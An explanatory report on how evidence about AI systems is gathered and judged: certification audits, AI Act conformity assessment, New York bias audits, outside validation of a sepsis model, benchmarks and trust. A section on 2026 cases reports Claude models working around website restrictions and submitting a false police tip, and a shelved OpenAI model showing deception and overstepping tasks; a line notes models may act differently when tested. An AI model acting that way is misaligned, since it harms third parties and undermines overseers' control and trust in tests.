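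The case of the French breast implant maker PIP shows why the difference between auditing procedures and testing products matters. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and audited it from 1997. In 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. PIP's founder told police that staff hid this from the auditors, whose visits the company knew about in advance. PIP's written procedures were in order, but a laboratory test of a few implants would probably have exposed the fraud.

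In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law of the time had given notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits or to examine the devices. They had to do more only when there were signs that something was wrong. Current EU medical device rules require an unannounced audit at least once every five years. This requirement would apply to the skin-cancer program if it belongs to a higher risk class. Annex VII of the AI Act requires "periodic audits" and allows extra tests during them, but does not mention unannounced visits.

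### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit, step by step

Suppose the company behind the hiring program has 40 AI systems and wants a certificate for its management system.

The company first writes a scope statement, which sets out the activities, sites and systems that the management system covers. If the scope is "development and sale of recruitment software at the Lisbon office", the company's exam-scoring program is outside it. Limiting the scope in this way is normal. The first certificate that Amazon Web Services announced, in November 2024, covered four services, including one that transcribes speech. It gave customers no information about the company's other services.

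An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, such as documenting where data came from, recording events and assessing how a system affects people. In a **statement of applicability**, the company lists the controls it applies and justifies each one it leaves out. For example, a company that never obtains data from others could exclude the control on acquiring data. Customers rarely see this statement unless they ask, although it shows much more than the one-page certificate.

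In the first stage, the auditors read the policies, the scope and the statement of applicability, and decide whether the company is ready for a full audit.

In the second stage, the auditors interview staff and check records. If the company's procedure requires a bias test before each release, they might pick one release and ask for the test plan, the result and the signature. They would record a nonconformity if the report were missing, but not if the result was poor and a manager had accepted it with written reasons, as the procedure allows. This is because ISO/IEC 42001, like the specification on unwanted bias, sets no limit on the amount of bias.

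Auditors cannot read everything, so they check a sample. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems, 4 of which lack a bias test, and auditors examine the records of 6 systems chosen at random. The chance that they miss all four is about 51 per cent. If 20 systems lacked the test, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 per cent. Sampling is therefore likely to reveal that a company ignores its own procedures, but it will probably miss a lapse in a single system.

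Before a company gets the certificate, it must correct serious nonconformities and have an accepted plan for correcting minor ones. The certificate is valid for three years, and the company needs a new full audit before it expires. In the meantime, auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers part of the management system. A provider that retrains a model every week would release about 50 versions between annual audits.

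ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certification bodies that carry out these audits. It covers what their staff must know about AI and how they calculate the time an audit needs. Certification bodies had already issued certificates in 2024 under general rules for all management systems. A reader might therefore check a certificate's date and whether the certification body's accreditation now refers to ISO/IEC 42006.

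The table compares what the auditors look at with what a customer of the hiring program would still not know.

| Property | What the auditors can confirm | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | The company defined tests and criteria and followed them for the systems in the sample | How many qualified applicants the program rejects, and whether the company's limit was strict |
| Data | The company documented its requirements for data quality and where the data came from | Whether the past applications resemble the chain's applicants, and how many labels are wrong |
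| Bias | The company assessed possible effects on people and groups | Selection and error rates for any group |

The sample may not even have included the hiring program. The certificate still has some value, because a company that keeps no records of its tests is unlikely to notice when a program gets worse. Whether certified companies build better systems is a separate, empirical question.

### EN 18286 and the first presumption of conformity

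Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is a management system standard, but its aim is narrower. The October 2025 draft defines quality as compliance with the AI Act's rules for providers. It contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality standard, which includes customers' expectations. The draft requires the provider to have processes for testing, managing data, dealing with suppliers, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

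The provider chooses which systems its quality management system covers and how to show that each one meets the Act's requirements. It can use harmonised standards, the Commission's specifications, other standards, its own technical solutions or any mixture of these. The draft's example of an in-house solution is a maker of fall detectors who works from a detailed risk assessment. A provider could therefore comply fully with EN 18286 and still choose a weak test of accuracy.

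Digital Policy Alert records that Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited the standard in October 2026. The legal effect of that citation depends on Annex ZA, which matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act. Annex ZA reportedly covers only Article 17(1), which lists what a quality management system must contain, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), on when the provider must write and update the technical documentation. This fits CEN-CENELEC's statement that the standard helps companies show conformity "especially" with Article 17.

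The dispute over whether the presumption of conformity can extend to Article 17 affects how much an authority must presume. In its request for the standards, the European Commission described the presumption as one of conformity with Articles 9 to 15. If that is the limit, and the reported coverage is right, an authority must presume only that the provider wrote its documentation in time and keeps it current. If the presumption can extend to Article 17, as the 2026 amendment seems to support, the authority must also presume that the quality management system is adequate.

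Even on the generous reading, the first presumption of conformity under the AI Act covers only process. If an authority suspects that the hiring program rejects too many qualified applicants, a company that follows EN 18286 still has the burden of proving that the program's accuracy is appropriate and its data sufficiently representative.

The Act also does not require anyone to buy a certificate for EN 18286. The presumption of conformity comes from following the standard, so a provider under internal control can check for itself that it does so. If a provider needs a notified body, that body decides on the provider's quality management system, even if the provider already has a certificate.

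### Schemes that assess the system itself

AI Verify, a testing framework with free software that Singapore's government launched in 2022, covers 11 principles. For three of them (fairness, robustness and explainability), a company runs technical tests on its own model and data. For the others, such as accountability and human oversight, the company answers questions about its procedures and points to documents. The software then compiles a report that the company can show to customers.

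AI Verify's original tests suit programs that sort cases into classes or estimate quantities, so they would work on the hiring program. The report could give the true positive rate for each group of applicants, a figure that no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate contains. But AI Verify sets no pass mark, and a company that tests its own system also chooses the test data. AI Verify's makers warn that a tested system may still be biased or unsafe.

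In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation tried out independent testing by pairing 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms learned that they could seldom rely on existing test data and often had to create their own. They also recommended examining the steps inside an application as well as its final output. For example, if a chatbot answers questions from a company's files, a tester would check which file it retrieved before judging the answer.

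The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published an assessment catalogue in 2021 that comes closer to an assurance case. It has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each, the assessor first rates how much harm a failure could do. If the rating is above low, the developer sets criteria, in numbers where possible, and documents measures covering the data, the model, the surrounding software and operation. The developer then argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The last step is to weigh conflicts between the dimensions, such as when greater transparency exposes personal data.

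For the hiring program, the catalogue would require the company to choose a fairness measure, set a tolerance and justify both. An assessor could reject a poor justification. But the catalogue doesn't specify a tolerance, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether a gap of 8 percentage points is acceptable.

Formal standards for schemes like these are still being prepared. The European draft prEN 18285 is meant to provide a framework for assessing the conformity of AI systems. ISO/IEC 42007 is meant to guide organisations that design certification schemes, which set out what an assessor examines, against which requirements and by which methods. These documents could settle practical questions, such as which updates end a certificate's validity, but someone would still have to set the limits on error rates in a scheme for hiring software.

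### Who pays the auditor

A company that wants a certificate usually chooses and pays the certification body. An auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient auditor.

The best evidence on how much an auditor's independence matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80 per cent less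 likely than those working under the usual system to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

Certification bodies can reply that they work under much stricter rules and that the well-known ones have reputations to protect. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids them from advising clients on the management systems they certify, and an accreditation body can suspend them. The AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and to carry liability insurance. A provider must declare that it hasn't filed the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies tell one another about refusals, which makes it harder for a provider to try one body after another.

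These rules probably make falsification rarer in Europe than it was in Gujarat. They do less to stop auditors from asking few follow-up questions, which is harder to detect and easier to excuse. Repeating a smoke measurement can also reveal an error in the first one, but two auditors can honestly disagree about whether a bias review was thorough enough.

### Competence and access

An auditor of the hiring program would need to understand confidence intervals, discrimination law and recruitment. Few people know all three, so certification bodies send teams. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have enough staff with experience of the relevant types of AI and data. Under the amended Act, member states also use a list of codes to specify which types of system each body may assess, so expertise in medical images does not qualify a body to assess face recognition. These rules are sensible, but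 assessors gain experience mainly by assessing, and the Act requires few Annex III systems to be assessed by a notified body.

Auditors also need access to the evidence. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs will miss problems. Access to the model's parameters lets auditors search for failures more efficiently and study their causes, and access to documents and data shows them where to look. Companies object that such access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the company's premises or through an interface that lets them perform the necessary operations without releasing the parameters.

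Annex VII gives assessors access to data more readily than to models. Putting data first seems right for the skin-cancer program, because assessors would learn more from new photographs with confirmed diagnoses than from the parameters. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because nobody can list all the inputs it will receive. For a voluntary certificate, an auditor has only the access that the client's contract allows.

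### Proposals for more independent certification

The changes tested in Gujarat would be fairly easy to copy. At present a provider may choose any notified body. A national authority could instead assign bodies to providers from a rota, collect the fees in a common fund and have a second body repeat a few tests each year. Assignment would be somewhat less efficient, since a provider might get a body that doesn't know its products, but the authority could limit the rota to bodies with the right expertise.

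Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes a more ambitious scheme, in which governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. Companies would still choose and pay their regulator, but a regulator would lose its licence if its clients caused too much harm. The scheme depends on the government being able to measure that harm, which is much easier for traffic accidents than for unfair rejections by a hiring program.

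*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in finance, health and environmental protection. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to hold the makers of algorithms accountable, and that much depends on who selects the auditors, what they may see and what happens after a bad result. If a high-risk system fails a notified body's assessment under the AI Act, the provider can't get the certificate it needs to sell the system lawfully. A company that fails an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can keep selling the same system, and its customers may never learn that it failed.

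## Does the evidence predict how systems behave in use?

Test reports, technical files and certificates are worth the effort only if they help people foresee how a system will behave once they depend on it. The obvious check is to compare a system's figures from before release with its record afterwards. Nobody can do this for the evidence the AI Act requires, because its high-risk rules do not apply yet. But there are records from older rules, starting with a law on programs that rank job applicants.

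### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, made New York City the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

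The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For the hiring program, with selection rates of 31 and 45 per cent, it is 0.69. Auditors calculate it for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with the law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

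For tools that score people instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The groups can look much more equal by this measure than they are among the people an employer selects using the scores. Suppose 2,000 people apply to the supermarket chain, half from each group, and 540 people from group A and 460 from group B score above the median. The audit would divide 460 by 540 and report a ratio of 0.85. But the chain interviews only the 200 people with the highest scores. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about 117 of those 200 come from group A and 83 from group B, a ratio of 0.71.

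The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether its tool is covered. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also don't specify whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

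For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer has no tool, has decided its tool doesn't count, or is withholding a bad audit.

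The audits that employers published were nearly all favourable, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the limit in the four-fifths rule. Selective publication may explain some of this. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Publishing such a report could help someone sue for discrimination, so a cautious lawyer might prefer to risk a fine for withholding it.

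For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to, because each audit reports many ratios. If an audit has 20 ratios and each has an independent 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one will be is about 37 per cent.

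The data behind the ratios were often poor. About one in six reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores don't differ systematically between groups, so they provide no evidence about the tool. Employers can also pool their data, so a company may publish an audit containing few or none of its own applicants.

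In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. Suppose the hiring program also assessed 200 people who did not state their group, and all of them were from group B. If the program rejected them all, group B's selection rate would be 310 ÷ 1,200, or 25.8 per cent. If it selected them all, the rate would be 510 ÷ 1,200, or 42.5 per cent. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.94. On this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share would be 28 per cent.

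The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the city council that it had received few complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and was given no new resources for the work when the law passed. The small number of complaints turned out to be weak evidence that employers were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that 75 per cent of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed and found at least 17 potential problems, compared with the one the department had found.

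The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Another law firm briefing, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks.

Nobody has yet been able to test whether a good ratio one year predicts a good one the next. Gerchick and colleagues found follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and without version numbers they could not tell whether a tool had changed in between. Still, outsiders could discover these faults because the law's audits were public, which is an advantage over the AI Act, where most of the required evidence will go only to authorities and notified bodies.

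### When hospitals repeat a developer's test

Outside validation means someone other than the developer testing a system, ideally on data from a place where people use it. A well-known example involves a model released in 2018 by Epic, a US company that sells software for hospital records. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

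Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of this version have produced values from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

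One likely cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one. Epic released a second version in 2022 that dealt with this and other criticisms. Hospitals can adjust it to their own patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of Epic's model on 227,091 stays at four US health systems. Epic had told them in a video meeting that its own tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. They measured 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the developer's figure roughly matched the independent result. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site.

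To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases.

| Health system | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

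An accurate AUROC did not give a hospital the information it most needed, which was what share of sepsis cases an alert threshold would catch and how likely a flagged patient was to develop sepsis. Michigan would have to trigger alerts at a score of 14 to catch as large a share of cases as Emory catches at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but sepsis was much rarer there than in Oregon, so a flagged patient was less likely to develop it.

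The result also depends on what researchers count. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues tested whether each high score preceded sepsis within four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one that did.

On Epic's advice, they also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. At Michigan this excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share the model caught there from 60 to about 42 per cent. Epic could fairly reply that no program can predict a condition a patient already has on arrival, but a hospital manager who reads "60 per cent" might not realise that the figure excludes those patients.

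Most medical models never get such a thorough test. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* reviewed 84 studies covering 235 models that predict which patients will die. Few of the models had been rigorously validated on outside data, and most of the studies had a high risk of bias. The average AUROC was 0.79 across the outside tests that the review could combine, but results varied widely.

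Working conditions can cause problems even for an accurate model. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) is an observational study of nurses in Thailand using a Google system to examine photographs of the retina. The system rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because some clinics had no room they could darken. In the American trial of a similar system, about 4 per cent of patients got no result.

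Outside validation seems to be the most useful evidence in this section, because it gave reason to doubt the first sepsis model and to have some confidence in the second. But Michigan's results came late, three years after the first version's release and four years after the second's. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, and 95 were using the second.

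### Whether a benchmark measures what its name promises

Developers of language models rely heavily on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark has construct validity if its score reflects the ability it is named for. A mathematics exam written in difficult English has weaker construct validity because it partly measures English.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that have no agreed definition. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance. Some benchmarks also reused questions because they were convenient. For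 example, questions from a school competition that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model that answers them well may still fail on the less convenient numbers in an electricity bill.

The review examined how researchers had designed the benchmarks, not how the models performed later, so it doesn't show whether well-justified and carefully defined benchmarks are better at predicting performance in use.

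In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details and did not always recognise the right suggestion among several. Scores on medical exam questions and tests with simulated patients did not predict these results.

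The three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But whatever the model, if members of the public will use the system, the provider has to include them in the final test.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

### Do certified companies perform better?

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how a company organises its work, so the certificate can predict how a system behaves only if better organisation leads to better systems. The standard dates only from 2023, but researchers have spent decades studying companies certified to ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO 14001 (environmental management), which have a similar structure.

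Some of the results are encouraging. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching adopters of ISO 9001 with similar non-adopters. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied more than 3,000 US facilities subject to air pollution law and concluded that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with that law.

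Growth after certification doesn't prove that a company's work got better. In *The effect of certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), Terlaak and King followed US factories for 11 years. Factories grew after certification, but operational improvements did not explain the growth. The effect of certification on growth was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about their suppliers, which suggests that the certificate itself attracted customers.

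*Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that much of the environmental management system was ceremonial, with little connection to daily work. *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) surveyed certified firms in China and found that some followed the standard every day, others mainly when an audit was due. Firms took the standard more seriously when their customers monitored them and when they expected penalties for lapses.

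Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, which is a problem for all these studies. Well-run companies may find certification easier, in which case they would have outperformed other companies even without it. Matching companies by size and industry reduces this problem but cannot account for unrecorded differences, such as the quality of the managers.

The findings probably apply partly to AI. An audit can push a disorganised company to keep records and assign responsibilities, whatever it makes. But a factory's customers can measure the parts they receive, and regulators can measure its emissions. The supermarket chain never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so it can do little of the monitoring that made Chinese firms take their standard seriously. A company's AI system may also change every week, while a factory can make the same valve for ten years. A buyer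 could reasonably treat the certificate as a sign that somebody at the company is responsible for testing, and then ask for the test results.

### Two cases from 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites were run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) that one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site in July. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the impact as minimal,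 but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic had announced in January 2025 that it held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. These certificates usually last three years, so this one would run until early 2028 if the company passes its annual audits. It covers Anthropic's management system and is not a promise to customers about Claude's behaviour, such as whether it will stop when it meets a restriction. The events do not show that Anthropic breached the standard.

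The case also provides some evidence in favour of management systems. Anthropic investigated the incidents, published an embarrassing account of them and changed its procedure, much as a standard on incidents and corrective action would require. Outsiders cannot tell whether the certificate contributed to this response, since a company with the same culture might have done the same without one. The two-month delay is evidence against management systems, because a good monitoring process should notice a message to the police sooner. Auditors could check at their next visit whether the company has found the cause of the delay.

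In the second case, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

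OpenAI's test of GPT-6.1 Astra changed a decision, which must have cost the company money. That is much stronger evidence that a check works than a signature on a form. A provider that never rejects a model either builds only good ones or has limits that are too loose. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. And because nobody used the model at scale, there is no record of its behaviour in use to compare with the test results, so outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI avoided a serious problem or reacted to a false alarm.

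OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. When a model passes after its predecessor failed, an assessor should ask whether the tests were new. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe model one time in five. If a company submits three unsafe versions and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. The chance is higher if engineers used the failed test to decide what to repair. There is no sign that this explains the result for GPT-6.2 Astra, but a company could rule it out by keeping some tests from the engineers until the end.

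### Why evidence expires

Even a perfect test covers only one version of a system, used for one purpose in one set of conditions. Any of these can change after the assessment.

The population can change while the software stays the same, which engineers call drift. In Oregon, 26 per cent of the patients the sepsis model flagged developed sepsis, compared with 6.4 per cent of all patients. If the overall rate fell to MetroHealth's 1.8 per cent and the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 8 per cent of flagged patients would develop sepsis, and nurses who had learned to respond quickly to alerts would find that eleven in twelve were false.

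An update can introduce errors that users don't expect, even when it makes a system more accurate overall. Suppose the first version of the skin-cancer program is wrong on 80 of 1,000 photographs and the second on only 60. If the first version got 40 of those 60 right, doctors who have learned when to rely on the program will meet errors where they don't expect them. Ferrario and Hatherley describe update compatibility as a way to limit this problem. Developers constrain an update so that the system's behaviour stays the same where users depend on it, which may reduce the gain in accuracy.

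The effects of small updates can also add up. If the hiring program rejects 20 per cent of qualified applicants and each of ten updates adds half a percentage point, the rate reaches 25 per cent, although no single update looks alarming. A provider should therefore compare each new version with both the version it originally assessed and the previous one.

New uses are harder for the provider to notice. The supermarket chain might start using the hiring program to choose staff for promotion. The software would be the same and its test report genuine, but the tests involved outside applicants and their CVs, not employees whom the managers already know.

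Retesting everything after each change would take a lot of work. A provider that releases a new version every week would need about 300 new failure-free tests each week, or 15,600 a year, to support the claim that each version "fails less than 1 per cent of the time". Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards sort checks by how often they are needed. Software could continuously track some measures, such as the share of applicants the program selects. Staff would repeat structured tests at intervals, and the provider would formally reassess the system only after changes that affect its purpose, risks or performance limits.

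Continuous monitoring works best for things that software can count immediately. The hiring program's selection rate is available every evening, but its error rate may take a year to emerge, because managers first have to see how the new staff perform. The selection rate can also stay steady after the program has begun to select the wrong people.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

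The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change takes over the provider's duties. The chain that adapts a hiring program to decide promotions could therefore become responsible for the technical documentation of software it did not write.

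For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and described in the documentation. The exemption is sensible because a program designed to retrain every month should not need a new certificate each time, but it also gives the provider a reason to describe the planned changes broadly. An assessor learns much less from "monthly retraining on new applications" than from "monthly retraining, with release only if no group's false negative rate rises by more than 1 percentage point".

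Whether a change affects compliance depends partly on limits the provider chose. If the provider's limit for rejecting qualified applicants is 25 per cent, an update that raises the rate for group B from 20 to 24 per cent stays within it, and the provider could argue that no substantial modification has taken place. The employer and the applicants would still want to know about the increase. Ferrario and Hatherley note that many permitted changes, including shifts in performance for particular groups, can alter how far users should rely on a system.

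Under Ferrario's stricter test, a system remains the same over time only if it keeps its function, the commitments that define when it works properly, and the degree to which it meets them. By this test, the emergency triage system, for which the provider had sold licences to twelve institutions, had become a different system after its month of retraining and other changes, unless the original commitments provided for those changes.

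Those twelve licences raise the question of when two copies count as the same system at the same time, which Ferrario argues the Act largely leaves to other rules. In another of Ferrario's examples, a vendor offers two airports face recognition systems built on the same models. One is faster and costs more. Officials consider them the same product because passengers have to queue anyway, while the vendor calls the faster one substantially different. The dispute is about price, but the answer would also determine whether a test report for one system is evidence about the other.

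Each of the four health systems had the second version of the sepsis model fine-tuned on its own past patients before using it. Although the name and developer were the same at every site, the score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 to 37. Ferrario recommends that providers state a system's purpose precisely enough to test and report its performance in a standard form that allows comparison between sites. A hospital about to install the model could then ask for results from hospitals with similar patients, but it would still need to test its own copy before using it to alert doctors.

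## Does the evidence lead people to trust the right systems?

A hospital can test its own copy of a sepsis model, but its patients, like most people affected by AI systems, see at most a label, a stated accuracy or a summary of someone else's tests. In experiments, such information often raises people's trust, though usually only slightly. Far fewer researchers have checked whether it makes people trust good systems more than bad ones.

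### Can anyone trust a machine?

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For example, Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had overslept one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they relied on his habits, not on his goodwill.

Another philosopher, Onora O'Neill, argues that people should trust those who are honest, competent and reliable and refuse to trust those who aren't, so increasing trust overall is the wrong aim. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, she warned that publishing more information doesn't help people who can't check it.

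Some philosophers, including Ryan in *In AI We Trust* (2020), conclude that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. An AI system has no goodwill and nobody can hold it responsible, so a store manager can rely on a hiring program much as she relies on a lift. Only the people who built or sold the program could betray her. Ryan also worries that talk of trusting AI draws attention away from those people's responsibility.

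One reply to Ryan draws on Hawley's account, in which trusting means relying on a commitment. As Ferrario notes, the commitment need not be moral, so a system could be worthy of trust without having feelings. If a provider states that its program rejects at most 25 per cent of qualified applicants, the manager can rely on that commitment. Ryan could answer that the provider made the commitment, not the program, which seems right. But the manager still has to decide how far to depend on the program, and she can get that wrong whether she calls it trust or reliance.

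Researchers who study people's use of AI mostly set this dispute aside. They use "trust" for a person's willingness to rely on a system despite the harm it could do, and "reliance" for actually following its output. A person can rely on a system without trusting it. For example, an employee may follow a program she distrusts because her employer requires it.

The choice of words affects how people see a system. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The two groups judged three driving scenarios similarly, but those who had read "trustworthy" saw the AI as more benevolent, a quality Ryan says AI lacks.

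### Warranted trust and a test for it

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in relation to a stated behaviour, such as a level of accuracy, which it calls a "contract". A person trusts a model if she believes it can behave as stated and accepts the risk that it won't. Her trust is warranted only if it results from the model's actual ability to behave that way.

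Their example is a program with an attractive interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better interfaces and better models, so an attractive interface often comes with a good model. But a user who trusts the model because of its interface would trust it just as much if the model got worse. That trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good.

The definition implies a test with three steps:

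1. Measure people's trust.
2. Make the system worse, or better.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more people's trust changes in the right direction when a system's quality changes, the more of that trust is warranted. Suppose managers rate their trust in the hiring program at 70 out of 100, and researchers then make the program reject twice as many qualified applicants. If the rating drops to 50 after further use, the managers' trust responds to quality, but if there is no change, their trust is based on something else. The managers must also have something to lose, because ratings for a trivial task don't measure trust.

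Non-experts can also gain warranted trust "by proxy", through an expert's opinion. A certificate could work this way if a worse system lost its certificate and people then trusted it less. Most experiments cannot test this, because the researchers decide which systems get the label. These experiments can measure how strongly people respond to a label, but not whether real certifiers give it to better systems.

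### Studies that measured only how much people trusted

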